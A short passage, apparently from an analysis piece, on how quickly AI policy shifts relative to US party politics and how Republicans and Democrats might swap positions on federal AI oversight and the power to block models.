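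AI also changes faster than the parties do. Republicans took almost two decades to turn against emissions trading, while the attack on Hugging Face led to a state lawsuit in four months. Developers release several generations of models between congressional elections, so a technical proposal may be out of date before most voters know which party supports it. Campaigners opposed much the same reactors and vaccines for years, so those technologies had time to acquire lasting reputations.

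The parties may also switch positions. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Klaassen and colleagues expect that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the differences between states. Republicans might respond by opposing rules that some of them now sponsor. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might want the power to block models, a power many Democrats would not trust Trump with, and Republicans would then have more reason than Democrats to fear it. If the parties did switch, the predictions about which party will oppose each method would be wrong, though those about which methods will cause conflict could still hold.
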